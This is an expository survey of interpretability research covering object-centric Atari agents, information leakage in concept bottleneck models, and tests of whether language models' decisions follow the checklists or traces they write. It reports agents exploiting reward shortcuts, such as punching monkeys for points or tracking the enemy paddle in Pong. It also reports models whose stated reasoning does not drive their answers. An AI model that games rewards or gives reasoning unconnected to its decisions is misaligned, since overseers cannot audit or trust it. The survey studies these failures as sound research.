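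The list of objects made this reward easy to write, because the code needs only the kangaroo's position and movement. But the reward influenced the agent through training, and a pixel-based network could have been trained with the same one. The reward also doesn't constrain the finished policy, so the tree may still contain a branch that punches monkeys for points, and somebody would have to look for it. The reward's separate effect is hard to measure, because the guided agent also had fewer concepts and fewer actions to choose from.

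Extra rewards can cause new problems. In Skiing, the agent should pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between the flags. They then added a reward for speed. The final agent averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for an unguided agent and −4,336 for a human player.

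Pong allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of repair. Delfosse and colleagues also tried an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and observed that agents trained with it didn't rely on the enemy. Another training run might turn out differently, whereas removing the enemy from the list rules out the shortcut in every run.

### What the relations add

Delfosse and colleagues tested how much the relations matter by training agents whose selector had only the objects' properties. Removing the relations had a significant effect in only one of the nine games, Seaquest, when the selector was a neural network, but it lowered scores in six when the selector was a decision tree.

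They explain this by saying that a network can work out the relations itself. Vertical distance, for example, is one height minus another. A decision tree can't subtract, because each of its tests compares a single number with a fixed threshold. It needs only one test to find out whether the ball is above the paddle if it receives the vertical distance from paddle to ball. With only the two heights, it has to divide the screen into bands and check which band each object is in. The paddle's height ranges over 156 pixels, which would take about 16 bands of 10 pixels to cover.

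If the selector receives the objects' positions, pruning the distance between the two paddles may not stop it from following the enemy. A neural selector could still subtract one position from the other. A tree copied from that network would imitate the same behaviour, though less neatly. Deleting the enemy itself, as Delfosse and colleagues did, removes its position and every relation that depends on it.

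Although a network can compute relations, it may not learn to do so well. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of giving an agent the positions of objects. The usual way is to measure them from a corner of the screen. The alternative is to measure them from an "anchor", which in Atari games is usually the player:

relative position = object's position − player's position

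They treat velocities the same way. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. With ordinary coordinates, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.54, worse than a network that played from pixels (0.69), even though the transformer received exact positions. With relative coordinates, the transformer scored 1.10. A simpler network also improved, from 0.62 to 0.77.

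Derstroff and colleagues argue that an agent given ordinary coordinates has to learn the same response again for every part of the screen. A cauldron just to the right of the player has different coordinates on every platform, although the player should respond the same way each time. If this is right, the claim that networks can recompute relations needs some qualification, because the networks may have learned versions that work only in the places the agent visited during training.

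With relative coordinates, the agent's input also stays the same when everything on the screen shifts together, say 5 pixels to the left, so its policy must stay the same too. The agent can still tell where it is in many games, because they contain objects that never move, and the player's distance from one of these reveals its position on the screen.

### Objects read from the game's memory

All of these object-centric agents were given their objects, an advantage that a robot with a camera wouldn't have. SCoBots got theirs from OCAtari, a tool that reads objects from the game's memory almost without error, and Derstroff and colleagues used the same tool. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how an agent can choose actions once it has the objects, but they show very little about how it could find those objects in pixels. They also don't show that a learned extractor would produce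 concepts that match their labels, because the number labelled "ball" came from the game and so really was the ball's position.

Delfosse and colleagues tested what happens when the extractor makes mistakes. They gave each detection a 5 percent chance of failing and added random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents with neural selectors learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but the errors were random, and a real detector may make the same mistake every time a particular scene appears. The test also didn't include the decision trees that make SCoBots readable.

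Some games are hard to describe fully as a list of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player has to find a way through a maze. Delfosse and colleagues leave it to future work to represent mazes and platforms as concepts.

### Testing agents on easier games

The Pong result raises the question of how many other agents owe their scores to shortcuts. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 modified versions of 16 Atari games to test for such shortcuts. A year later the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games, and Blüml and colleagues used some of them in a much larger study.

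The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in a game's memory while the game is running. For example, to make Pong's enemy stand still, it monitors the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, it resets the enemy's vertical position to what it was a moment earlier.

Most of the variations are meant to make the game easier. An agent that fails at a harder game may have learned the right strategy but lack the skill to carry it out, so failure at an easier game gives more reason to suspect that it hasn't learned the strategy. To check that the changes made the games easier for people, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and analysed the results of 128 of them. Each player practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a modified version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games.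 They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames in most cases, and their networks didn't change during the test. The table shows scores before and after the change for people and for two pixel-based agents. IMPALA is another learning algorithm, used with a more complex network.

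| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: enemy stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |

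The Kangaroo scores are consistent with an agent that gets its points by punching monkeys, because it scores nothing when there are no monkeys. IMPALA held up best among the pixel-based agents, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

The study gives strong evidence that the agents' skills are brittle, but its comparison with people is less clear-cut. The human players all played the modified version last and could keep learning as they played, so some of their improvement may just be practice. They were also not very good at some of the games. In the modified Pong, they lost by 12 points on average, only a little better than PPO's 15. Because the study measures how much scores changed, players who scored low to begin with had less room to get worse.

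A large drop also does not always prove that an agent relied on a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops this way, but a network may also behave erratically because the new situation is unlike anything in its training. In Freeway, for example, the agent has to get a chicken across a busy road, and a network trained only with moving cars has never encountered a road full of stationary ones. In Pong, researchers could use a decision tree to identify the misleading cue. For most of the other games, they know that the agent fails but not what it was relying on.

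Blüml and colleagues also tested several object-centric agents. As they expected, changes of colour had very little effect on those that receive symbolic lists of objects, since colour can't influence the action if it isn't on the list. The extractor probably helps too, because it reads memory and will find a red boxer as easily as a white one. A detector that works from the screen might have more trouble when colours change.

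Most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance for all the object-centric agents. In Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, they all scored 0, as the PPO network had. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent in the study, at 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. But a bottleneck can only block shortcuts that depend on something it leaves out. Monkeys, cars and ice blocks are all on the list because an agent needs them to play the game, so the bottleneck can't block shortcuts that use them.

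HackAtari can alter only what a game keeps in memory. It can stop monkeys from appearing in Kangaroo, for example, but can't move the ladders. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit by rebuilding more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games, and the agents' scores again fell in most cases when the games were modified. Agents also found the same shortcuts in the rebuilt versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the originals. The rebuilt versions copy the rules of the originals but share none of their code, so these shortcuts probably come from the rules and rewards.

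## Concept bottlenecks that carry more than their labels say

SCoBots got their objects from the game's memory, so their labels were reliable. In most concept bottlenecks, g is a neural network that learns its concepts. It outputs a score for each concept, typically between 0 and 1, and the final stage f receives only these scores. But a score can contain information unrelated to its label, and f can learn to use that information, which researchers call leakage.

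### Two messages in one score

Suppose a model has to predict from a knee x-ray whether a patient needs surgery, and its only concept is "bone spurs". Half of the patients have bone spurs, half need surgery, and the two are unrelated. Someone who knew only whether a patient had bone spurs would have to guess about surgery and would be right half the time.

After training, g produces these scores:

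| Bone spurs | Needs surgery | Score for "bone spurs" |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 0.9 |
| Present | No | 0.6 |
| Absent | Yes | 0.4 |
| Absent | No | 0.1 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "present", g identifies bone spurs perfectly. But f can also predict surgery perfectly, by answering yes at 0.9 and 0.4 and no at 0.6 and 0.1. The x-ray must show some other sign that a patient needs surgery, and g has encoded it in the score for bone spurs.

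Mutual information makes this precise. I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true concept, Ĉ the score and Y the correct answer. Here I(C;Y) is 0 and I(Ĉ;Y) is 1 bit, enough to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. Leakage has occurred if

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

Leakage also makes edits unreliable. Suppose the model gives an x-ray a score of 0.6 for bone spurs, and a doctor confirms the spurs by setting the score to 1. Since f associates the highest scores with surgery, its answer will probably change from no to yes, although the doctor only agreed with the model.

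*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors routinely extract from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts describes. During training, the model's scores for these concepts can come to encode the spread as well. A doctor who then corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

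### Which designs let extra information through

Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts, and the two stages work together only afterwards. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

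λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

Designers also choose what passes between the stages. They can pass soft concepts, which are scores such as 0.6 and 0.9, or hard concepts, which are scores rounded to 0 or 1, so that 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1. Some designs add a residual side channel, so that the final stage computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the concept scores and ψ(x) is a set of extra, unlabelled numbers computed from the input x.

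For leakage to affect the answer, extra information has to enter the scores and f has to learn to use it. The designs differ in which of these steps they allow:

| Design | Can extra information enter the scores? | Can f learn to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training, soft concepts | Yes, as a by-product | No, f learns from true concepts |
| Sequential training, soft concepts | Yes, as a by-product | Yes |
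| Joint training, soft concepts | Yes, and training encourages it | Yes |
| Independent training, hard concepts | Very little, since each concept is only 0 or 1 | No |
| Any of these with a side channel | It doesn't need to | Yes, from the side channel |

The first of the five claims about structure is that the action (here, the answer) depends on the input only through the structure. This is false only for the design with a side channel. In the other designs, the input still affects the answer only through the bottleneck, however much extra information leaks through it.

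### The first demonstrations

Two papers from 2021 showed that leakage happens in practice. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used 36,369 knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had also worked with. They trained models to grade arthritis using just one of ten concepts, and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. The predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models' error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they achieved with all ten concepts. Their bottleneck evidently carried much more information than the one concept it was meant to hold. Independently trained models did about as well as the predictor, as they should.

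Sequential training also came fairly close to the true-concept predictor. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that it leaks too, though it had seemed a natural remedy because g never learns anything about the final task. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and gave f no information about the answer. Without leakage, f should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

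This happens because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary g learned between, say, fours and everything else. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it gets a slightly higher score, and f can use such differences to identify the digit. Nobody designed g to pass on this information, and nothing in its training rewarded it.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested models with a missing concept. In an artificial task, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. They measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, the best possible score without the third. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also contained information about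 the third quantity. When a spare, unlabelled output was added, it did not consistently learn the missing concept, and the labelled scores still contained information about it.

Rounding the scores stops much of this. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset much like the surgery example, where the concept is easy to detect but unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was 86 percent with soft concepts and 50 percent with hard ones. But rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In another dataset, the answer depended on whether the concept was ambiguous, and hard concepts scored only 52 percent. Lockhart and colleagues raised this to 95 percent by running g many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded results. The same method stayed at 50 percent on the first dataset,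 so it restored the uncertainty without the leak, at least in these small artificial examples.

Hard concepts don't completely solve this problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more information about the digit images than one might expect. One yes-or-no value carries at most one bit, but twenty of them can distinguish about a million cases.

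Margeloiu and colleagues found a different problem, even in independently trained models. When they mapped which pixels in bird photographs affected the concept "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. In this dataset, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so a network could infer the wing pattern from anything that reveals the species. The researchers warn that such maps may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so this evidence is weaker than the error rates.

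### Why standard training allows leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to be enough to predict its concept but doesn't require it to contain nothing else. In principle, a single score could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement.

One test for leakage used images of simple three-dimensional scenes, where the task was to name an object's shape. The concepts described other features of the scene and were little help. Models with a strict bottleneck got about 30 percent right, while a standard concept bottleneck model got 100 percent, so nearly all of the standard model's success depended on leakage. Its internal representation even contained information about the scene's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

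Their remedy adds a third term to the training objective, which penalises a score for differing from a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, since scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 1. If all images with bone spurs get nearly the same score, little variation is left to encode anything else.

At its strongest setting, this removed all the measured extra information on the simple scenes, but accuracy fell from 100 to 30 percent. It worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the standard model's representation reduced uncertainty about attributes left out of its concepts by 18.5 percent, and the strictest version's still reduced it by 17.6 percent. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell from 77.6 to 73.5 percent.

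### Measuring leakage

Ordinary test scores can't reveal leakage, because a model may predict every concept correctly and still leak, as in the surgery example. Parisini and colleagues therefore turned the definition into a measure, the concepts-task leakage score:

CTL = I(Ĉ;Y)/H(Y) − I(C;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the measure can't exceed 1. Negative values, which mean the model has learned the concept badly, count as 0. The surgery model scores 1. For several concepts, the measure is the average across them. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much the model's scores for two concepts reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do.

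To check these measures, Parisini and colleagues replaced models' scores with the true concepts. Two of their models had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the task, and differed only in the weight λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With the true concepts, the first model's task accuracy stayed perfect, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points because its f had come to depend on details of the scores that the true concepts lacked. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is informative but far from exact.

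Parisini and colleagues point out that, in a concept bottleneck, a drop in accuracy after such edits always indicates leakage, but good performance after edits doesn't rule it out. When they used their measures to look for causes, they found that removing a substantial share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a final stage too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. The second result is awkward for designers, who often choose a simple final stage because people can read it. If that stage can't express the true relationship between the concepts and the answer, training may hide the missing part in the scores.

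*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different quantity, I(Y;Ĉ|C), which is how much all the scores together reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts. It can detect a code that CTL would miss, in which two scores reveal the answer only in combination. But it is harder to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues have to train two classifiers to approximate it, and the result depends on the type of classifier. Some of their estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Their tests mostly used synthetic data.

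A low leakage score also doesn't prove that a model's answer has to pass through its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed CTL for four kinds of concept model, using a single training run of each. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and an energy-based model only 0.002. The energy-based model's concept scores leaked almost nothing because the model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

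### When the concepts are incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary, although most of this research treats it as a defect. People rarely have labels for every concept that matters to a task, and a model that relies only on an incomplete set of concepts cannot be accurate. On a version of the bird task with 22 of the usual 112 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 48 percent of the birds correctly, while a model with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73 percent.

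Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when a person edits that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for wrong answers given after all the concepts are set to their true values. The penalty trains f to use the concepts for what they describe and the side channel for the rest.

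When concepts were missing, some leaky models barely responded to edits without the penalty, but with it, correcting the concepts raised their accuracy. The penalty also led the model with the side channel to give weight to much the same concepts as the independent one. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5.

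This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond sensibly to edits, but it doesn't show that the concepts account for its decisions. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, so most of the 25-point gain in accuracy must come from the 500 unlabelled numbers. Even if each number has a small weight, together they can change the model's answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse the correct answer with the model's answer. Twenty-two concepts can fully explain why a strict bottleneck predicted a species, even when the prediction was wrong, although they can't explain why a bird belongs to its species.

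Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from mostly the same facts. If the concepts are insufficient and no more labels are available, they think designers should accept that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. The better choice depends on the purpose. A birdwatcher who wants accurate answers and the ability to give hints should prefer the leaky model, but a safety engineer can't use it if they need to know that nothing outside the listed concepts affected a decision.

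### From classifiers to agents

Forcing an agent's decisions to pass through labelled concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that each concept carries only what its label says. This matters most for the claim that deleting a concept removes its information. Deleting the enemy paddle from the Pong agent's list of objects worked because the remaining numbers came from the game's memory and from fixed calculations. If a network had instead learned to produce "ball height" from the screen while training for reward, small variations in that number could encode the enemy's height, and deleting the entry labelled "enemy" would not remove that information.

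It is less clear whether this happens in practice, because most of the evidence on leakage comes from supervised learning, where a model gives one answer to one input and people supply the correct answers. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), an exception, describes reinforcement-learning agents whose policies contain a concept bottleneck and are trained in a way that resembles joint training. A comparison with a sequential version gave some confidence that the agents weren't succeeding by "hacking" their concept estimates. The paper also tests for leakage by replacing those estimates with the true concepts from the environment, which can reveal leakage but can't rule it out.

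## Language models that fill in a checklist before deciding

When a person corrects a concept in a strict concept bottleneck, the model recomputes its answer from the corrected concepts. Developers now often ask language models for something that looks similar. In schema-guided reasoning, a model must fill in a fixed template, or schema, before it states its decision. The schema, such as a rubric or a list of yes-or-no questions, sets which intermediate steps the model writes and in what order.

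A developer can describe the template in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, constrained decoding software blocks any that would break the template, so the output always has the right form. But the decision may still not follow from the checklist answers. For example, a typical schema would accept the verdict "supported" after five items marked false.

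Readers of such output may easily assume that the steps produced the decision. The documentation of dottxt, which offers structured-output software, recommends that each classification include the evidence that "drove the decision". This assumes that the decision would have changed to match if the evidence or the checklist had been different. Somov and colleagues tested this by editing what models had written and asking for the decision again.

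### A rubric with three items

Suppose a model grades a student's answer with a rubric of three items, worth 3, 2 and 5 points. It marks the first two true and the third false, and gives a score of 5, which agrees with the rubric. An experimenter changes the third item to true, leaves the student's answer alone, and asks for the score again. The edited rubric implies 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. A model that still answers 5 has not followed the rubric, and neither has one that answers 8, even though its score changed.

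Let m be the structure that the model wrote and m* the edited version. Let y and y* be the decisions the model gives with each, and let C be the fixed rule, so that C(m) is the decision that m implies. The two main measures are:

F_ID = share of cases in which y = C(m)

F_Strong = share of cases in which y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

"ID" stands for in-distribution, which here means the model's own unedited output. The gap is F_ID − F_Strong. Suppose a model grades 100 students. Its score agrees with its own rubric for 80 of them, and for 50 of those 80 it also agrees with the edited rubric. F_ID is then 80 percent, F_Strong is 50 percent, and the gap is 30 points. In the other 30 of those 80 cases, the model seemed to follow its original rubric, but its score did not agree with the edited one.

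A third measure, F_OOD (for "out-of-distribution"), is the share of cases in which y* = C(m*), whether or not the first decision agreed with the first structure.

### Four tasks and twelve models

Somov and colleagues used four benchmarks in which a fixed rule leads from the structure to the decision:

| Benchmark | Input | Structure | Decision | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | A student's answer to a chemistry question | Checklist of up to eight items | Number of true items | Flip an item |
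| AVeriTeC | A factual claim with evidence | Answers to yes-or-no questions about the claim | Supported or refuted | Flip an answer |
| TabFact | A statement and a table | A query that checks the statement against the table | True or false | Swap a column or an operator |
| CRUXEval | A short Python function and its argument | Trace of the variables' values at each line | The function's return value | Change a value |

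The twelve open-weight models, all from 2024 and 2025, came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The experimenters switched off random sampling and, to make the comparison fair, Qwen 3's reasoning mode. The models therefore had to state the decision immediately after the structure, with no written reasoning in between.

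To make an edit, the experimenters put the changed structure at the beginning of the model's reply, where its own would have been, cut the reply off just before the decision, and let the model continue. For RiceChem, the text ended with "Final grade (0-8):". If the model's original structure was correct, the edit introduced an error, and they call this a counterfactual edit. If the original was wrong, the edit replaced it with the correct one.

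In one RiceChem case, a student explained why each successive electron takes more energy to remove from silicon. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters changed one of the seven to false, and the model gave a 6, as it should have.

A second student gave a weaker answer to the same question, and the model gave it a 6. Somov and colleagues write that the model's checklist supports this grade, but the checklist they print has only four true items, so the model did not follow it. When they substituted the correct checklist, which has two true items, the model followed it and gave a 2.

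### How often the decision followed the edit

For eleven of the models, the gap averaged between 18 and 23 points on RiceChem, AVeriTeC and CRUXEval. These averages exclude the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, because its AVeriTeC results look unreliable. It judged only 40 percent of claims correctly, and none under the most forceful instructions. Guessing between two possible answers would get about 50 percent right, so the scoring software probably failed to parse many of the model's replies.

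The average hides large differences. The table shows, for five models, how often the decision agreed with the model's own structure, with the edited structure, and with both, in percent:

| Model | RiceChem: own | Edited | Both | AVeriTeC: own | Edited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 58 | 36 | 22 | 72 | 50 | 41 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 76 | 72 | 55 | 87 | 83 | 76 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 63 | 71 | 52 | 72 | 41 | 31 |
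| Qwen-3 32B | 85 | 86 | 75 | 85 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70 | 77 | 64 | 81 | 74 | 59 |

Somov and colleagues treat a gap between F_ID and F_Strong as a typical sign of unfaithful reasoning. But F_Strong requires a model to pass two tests and F_ID only one, so occasional slips will also produce a gap. On RiceChem, Qwen3-235B agreed with its own checklist 83 percent of the time and with the edited checklist equally often. If it had miscounted 17 percent of checklists at random, it would have got both right in 0.83 × 0.83, or 69 percent, of cases, close to the actual 70 percent. Its 13-point gap is therefore not evidence that it ignored the edits.

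A drop from the "own" column to the "edited" column is better evidence that a model didn't follow the structure. On RiceChem, the three largest models in the table show no drop. On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 32B drops from 85 to 60 percent and Qwen-3 8B from 72 to 41, while Falcon-3 7B barely changes. So some models kept their original verdict after the checklist changed, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model and the task.

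The TabFact gaps were mostly around 10 points or less, but they are harder to interpret because models rarely agreed with their own queries in the first place. Qwen-3 4B agreed with its own queries 29 percent of the time and with the edited queries 59 percent of the time. Since the decision is true or false, even a guess should match a working query about half the time, so many of the models' own queries probably didn't run, and the experimenters' replacements did.

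### Code that the model can run without its trace

The most capable model had the largest fall. In one example of the CRUXEval task, the function adds 1 to its argument and doubles the result, so it returns 8 when called with 3. A correct trace records x = 3 and then y = 4. The experimenters change the trace to y = 7, and a model that follows the changed trace should answer 14.

| Model | Correct answers (unedited) | Agrees with own trace | Agrees with edited trace |
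|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24% | 30% | 35% |
| Falcon-3 3B | 31% | 42% | 41% |
| Falcon-3 7B | 38% | 46% | 34% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 41% | 48% | 22% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 46% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 71% | 74% | 16% |

Qwen3-235B could almost certainly double 7. The source code was still in its prompt, and it could read code well enough to work out the return value without the trace. For such a model, the trace is a second source of information, which contradicts the code in the edited cases. A weaker model can't work out the answer as reliably, so the trace influences its answer more.

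*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* (2026) offers a similar explanation for free-form reasoning. It reports that a Gemma model did better on logic puzzles when experimenters corrupted its reasoning, and attributes this to answers the model had computed beforehand. A DeepSeek model working on school mathematics, however, did depend on its written steps.

The comparison between benchmarks supports the same conclusion. Without a checklist, models judged about 82 percent of AVeriTeC claims correctly, so they could already reach verdicts well on their own. On RiceChem, they gave the right grade only 27 percent of the time without one. Edits also reduced agreement more on AVeriTeC. It makes sense that a model would depend less on a structure it doesn't need, but four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule.

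However, the table probably exaggerates the difference between strong and weak models. Weak models write more wrong traces, so more of their edits are corrections, which agree with the code, rather than counterfactual edits, which contradict it. After a correction, following the trace and running the code lead to the same answer, so a success doesn't show which the model did. The 16 percent for Qwen3-235B still means it rarely followed a false trace, but the 35 percent for Gemma-2 2B doesn't mean it followed false traces twice as often.

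Somov and colleagues analyzed eight of the smaller models and found that they tended to follow counterfactual edits more often than corrections. They concluded that models are easier to disrupt than to correct. But corrections apply only where a model got the structure wrong, and those cases are presumably harder. Testing both kinds of edit on the same cases would give a fairer comparison.

### Edits that contradict the evidence

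A model that ignores a false trace and returns 8 has given the right answer for the function. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) treats edits to a model's reasoning this way, as a question of robustness. Recovering from a bad step serves a user who wants correct answers, but not an auditor who wants to know what produced a decision. The auditor would want the bad step to carry through to the answer, because only then does the written structure reveal the cause, so no model can satisfy both when the structure and the input disagree.

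An edit should also make sense where it appears. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) allows a valid edit to make a reasoning step false, but requires that the edit isolate that one change and that the step remain interpretable in its original context. Flipping a rubric item meets these conditions fairly well, since readers could disagree about whether a student explained something correctly. The code trace meets them less clearly. If x = 3 and a line sets y to x + 1, the value y = 7 is plainly a mistake, so to pass the test a model must accept a result that contradicts one line of code and then apply the next line correctly.

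*Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) shows how an incoherent edit can mislead researchers. Its method replaces a term in one premise of a logic puzzle with an invented word and checks whether the model's reasoning changes. In the first version of the experiment, a fault in generating the puzzles broke the chain of premises. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out the break instead of completing the chain, which at first looked like a distinctive strategy. After the researchers fixed the fault, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the renamed chain. The researchers had also switched models because Sonnet 4 was no longer available, but the broken puzzles alone are enough to explain the earlier behaviour.

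### Stronger instructions, training and tools

The standard prompt doesn't warn the model that anyone might alter its checklist, or tell it what to trust if the checklist and the evidence conflict. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two prompts that were more explicit. One mentions that the checklist might have been altered and tells the model to give the checklist priority. The other calls the checklist "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and adds that the model will be judged only on whether it complies.

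The most forceful prompt had inconsistent effects. On AVeriTeC, it raised F_Strong from 50 to 76 percent for Qwen-3 32B and from 59 to 75 percent for Llama-3.1 70B, but lowered it from 31 to 21 percent for Qwen-3 8B. On RiceChem, it helped Qwen3-235B, whose score rose from 70 to 86 percent, and hurt Llama-3.1 8B, whose score fell from 27 to 17 percent. On code traces, it made little difference to Qwen3-235B, whose score went from 15 to 14 percent. Instructions can evidently have a large effect on some of the bigger models, but a developer would have to test each model on each task to know what effect they have.

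The second remedy was Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The experimenters applied it to two models to try to make their decisions follow the structure. For Qwen-3 8B, F_Strong rose from 52 to 73 percent on RiceChem and from 30 to 37 percent on code traces, but stayed at about 30 percent on AVeriTeC. For Llama-3.1 8B, F_Strong on RiceChem rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

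The one large improvement, for Qwen-3 8B on RiceChem, came with a similar rise in F_ID, from 63 to 86 percent, so the gap was 11 points before training and 13 after. The model seems to have become better at turning any checklist into a grade, edited or not. That is still useful to someone who wants to edit a checklist and get the matching grade, but the grades were right 30 percent of the time both before and after training, presumably because the checklists were still often wrong.

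The third remedy moves the final step from the model to a tool. On RiceChem, the model is instructed to call a tool, `calculate_score`, with a list of true and false values copied from the checklist, instead of computing the grade itself. Ordinary software counts the true values, and its result is the decision. For TabFact, the model passes its query to a tool that runs it on the table. After an edit, the test is whether the model's tool call contains the edited structure.

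This nearly eliminated the gap, which fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and benchmark. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which had trouble writing the checklist as a correct list. How much the tool narrowed the gap on AVeriTeC is less clear, because the comparison starts from a gap of 63 points for Qwen-3 8B, while the detailed results for that model imply 41. Either way, the remaining gap on that benchmark was at most 3 points.

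Zabolotnii (2026), in *LLM StructCore*, divides the work in a similar way to fill in a 134-item form from the clinical notes of patients with shortness of breath. A language model condenses the notes into a structured summary, and deterministic code turns the summary into the completed form.

Using a tool lowered average accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, from 59 to 50 percent on AVeriTeC, from 49 to 28 on TabFact and from 40 to 30 on CRUXEval. Accuracy on RiceChem stayed about the same. Part of the loss may come from badly formed calls. Llama-3.2 3B fell from 52 to 9 percent on AVeriTeC, and wrong checklists alone are unlikely to explain accuracy that low. But some loss should be expected even when every call is valid, because if the model writes a wrong query and the software runs it as written, the model can no longer correct the decision by reading the table.

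Concept bottlenecks with incomplete concepts involve the same trade-off. On AVeriTeC, asking for a checklist lowered the average score of the eleven models with results for both conditions from 82 percent to about 61 percent, even with no tool involved.

### Computation or bypass

Somov and colleagues conclude from the tool experiment that models fail to follow their edited structures largely for computational reasons. On this view, a model that answers 5 instead of 10 has trouble adding up the rubric, and a calculator solves the problem. Yet they interpret the results on code traces as active bypass, in which the model works from the code instead of the trace. Both explanations could be right for different tasks, but the tool experiment can't distinguish between them.

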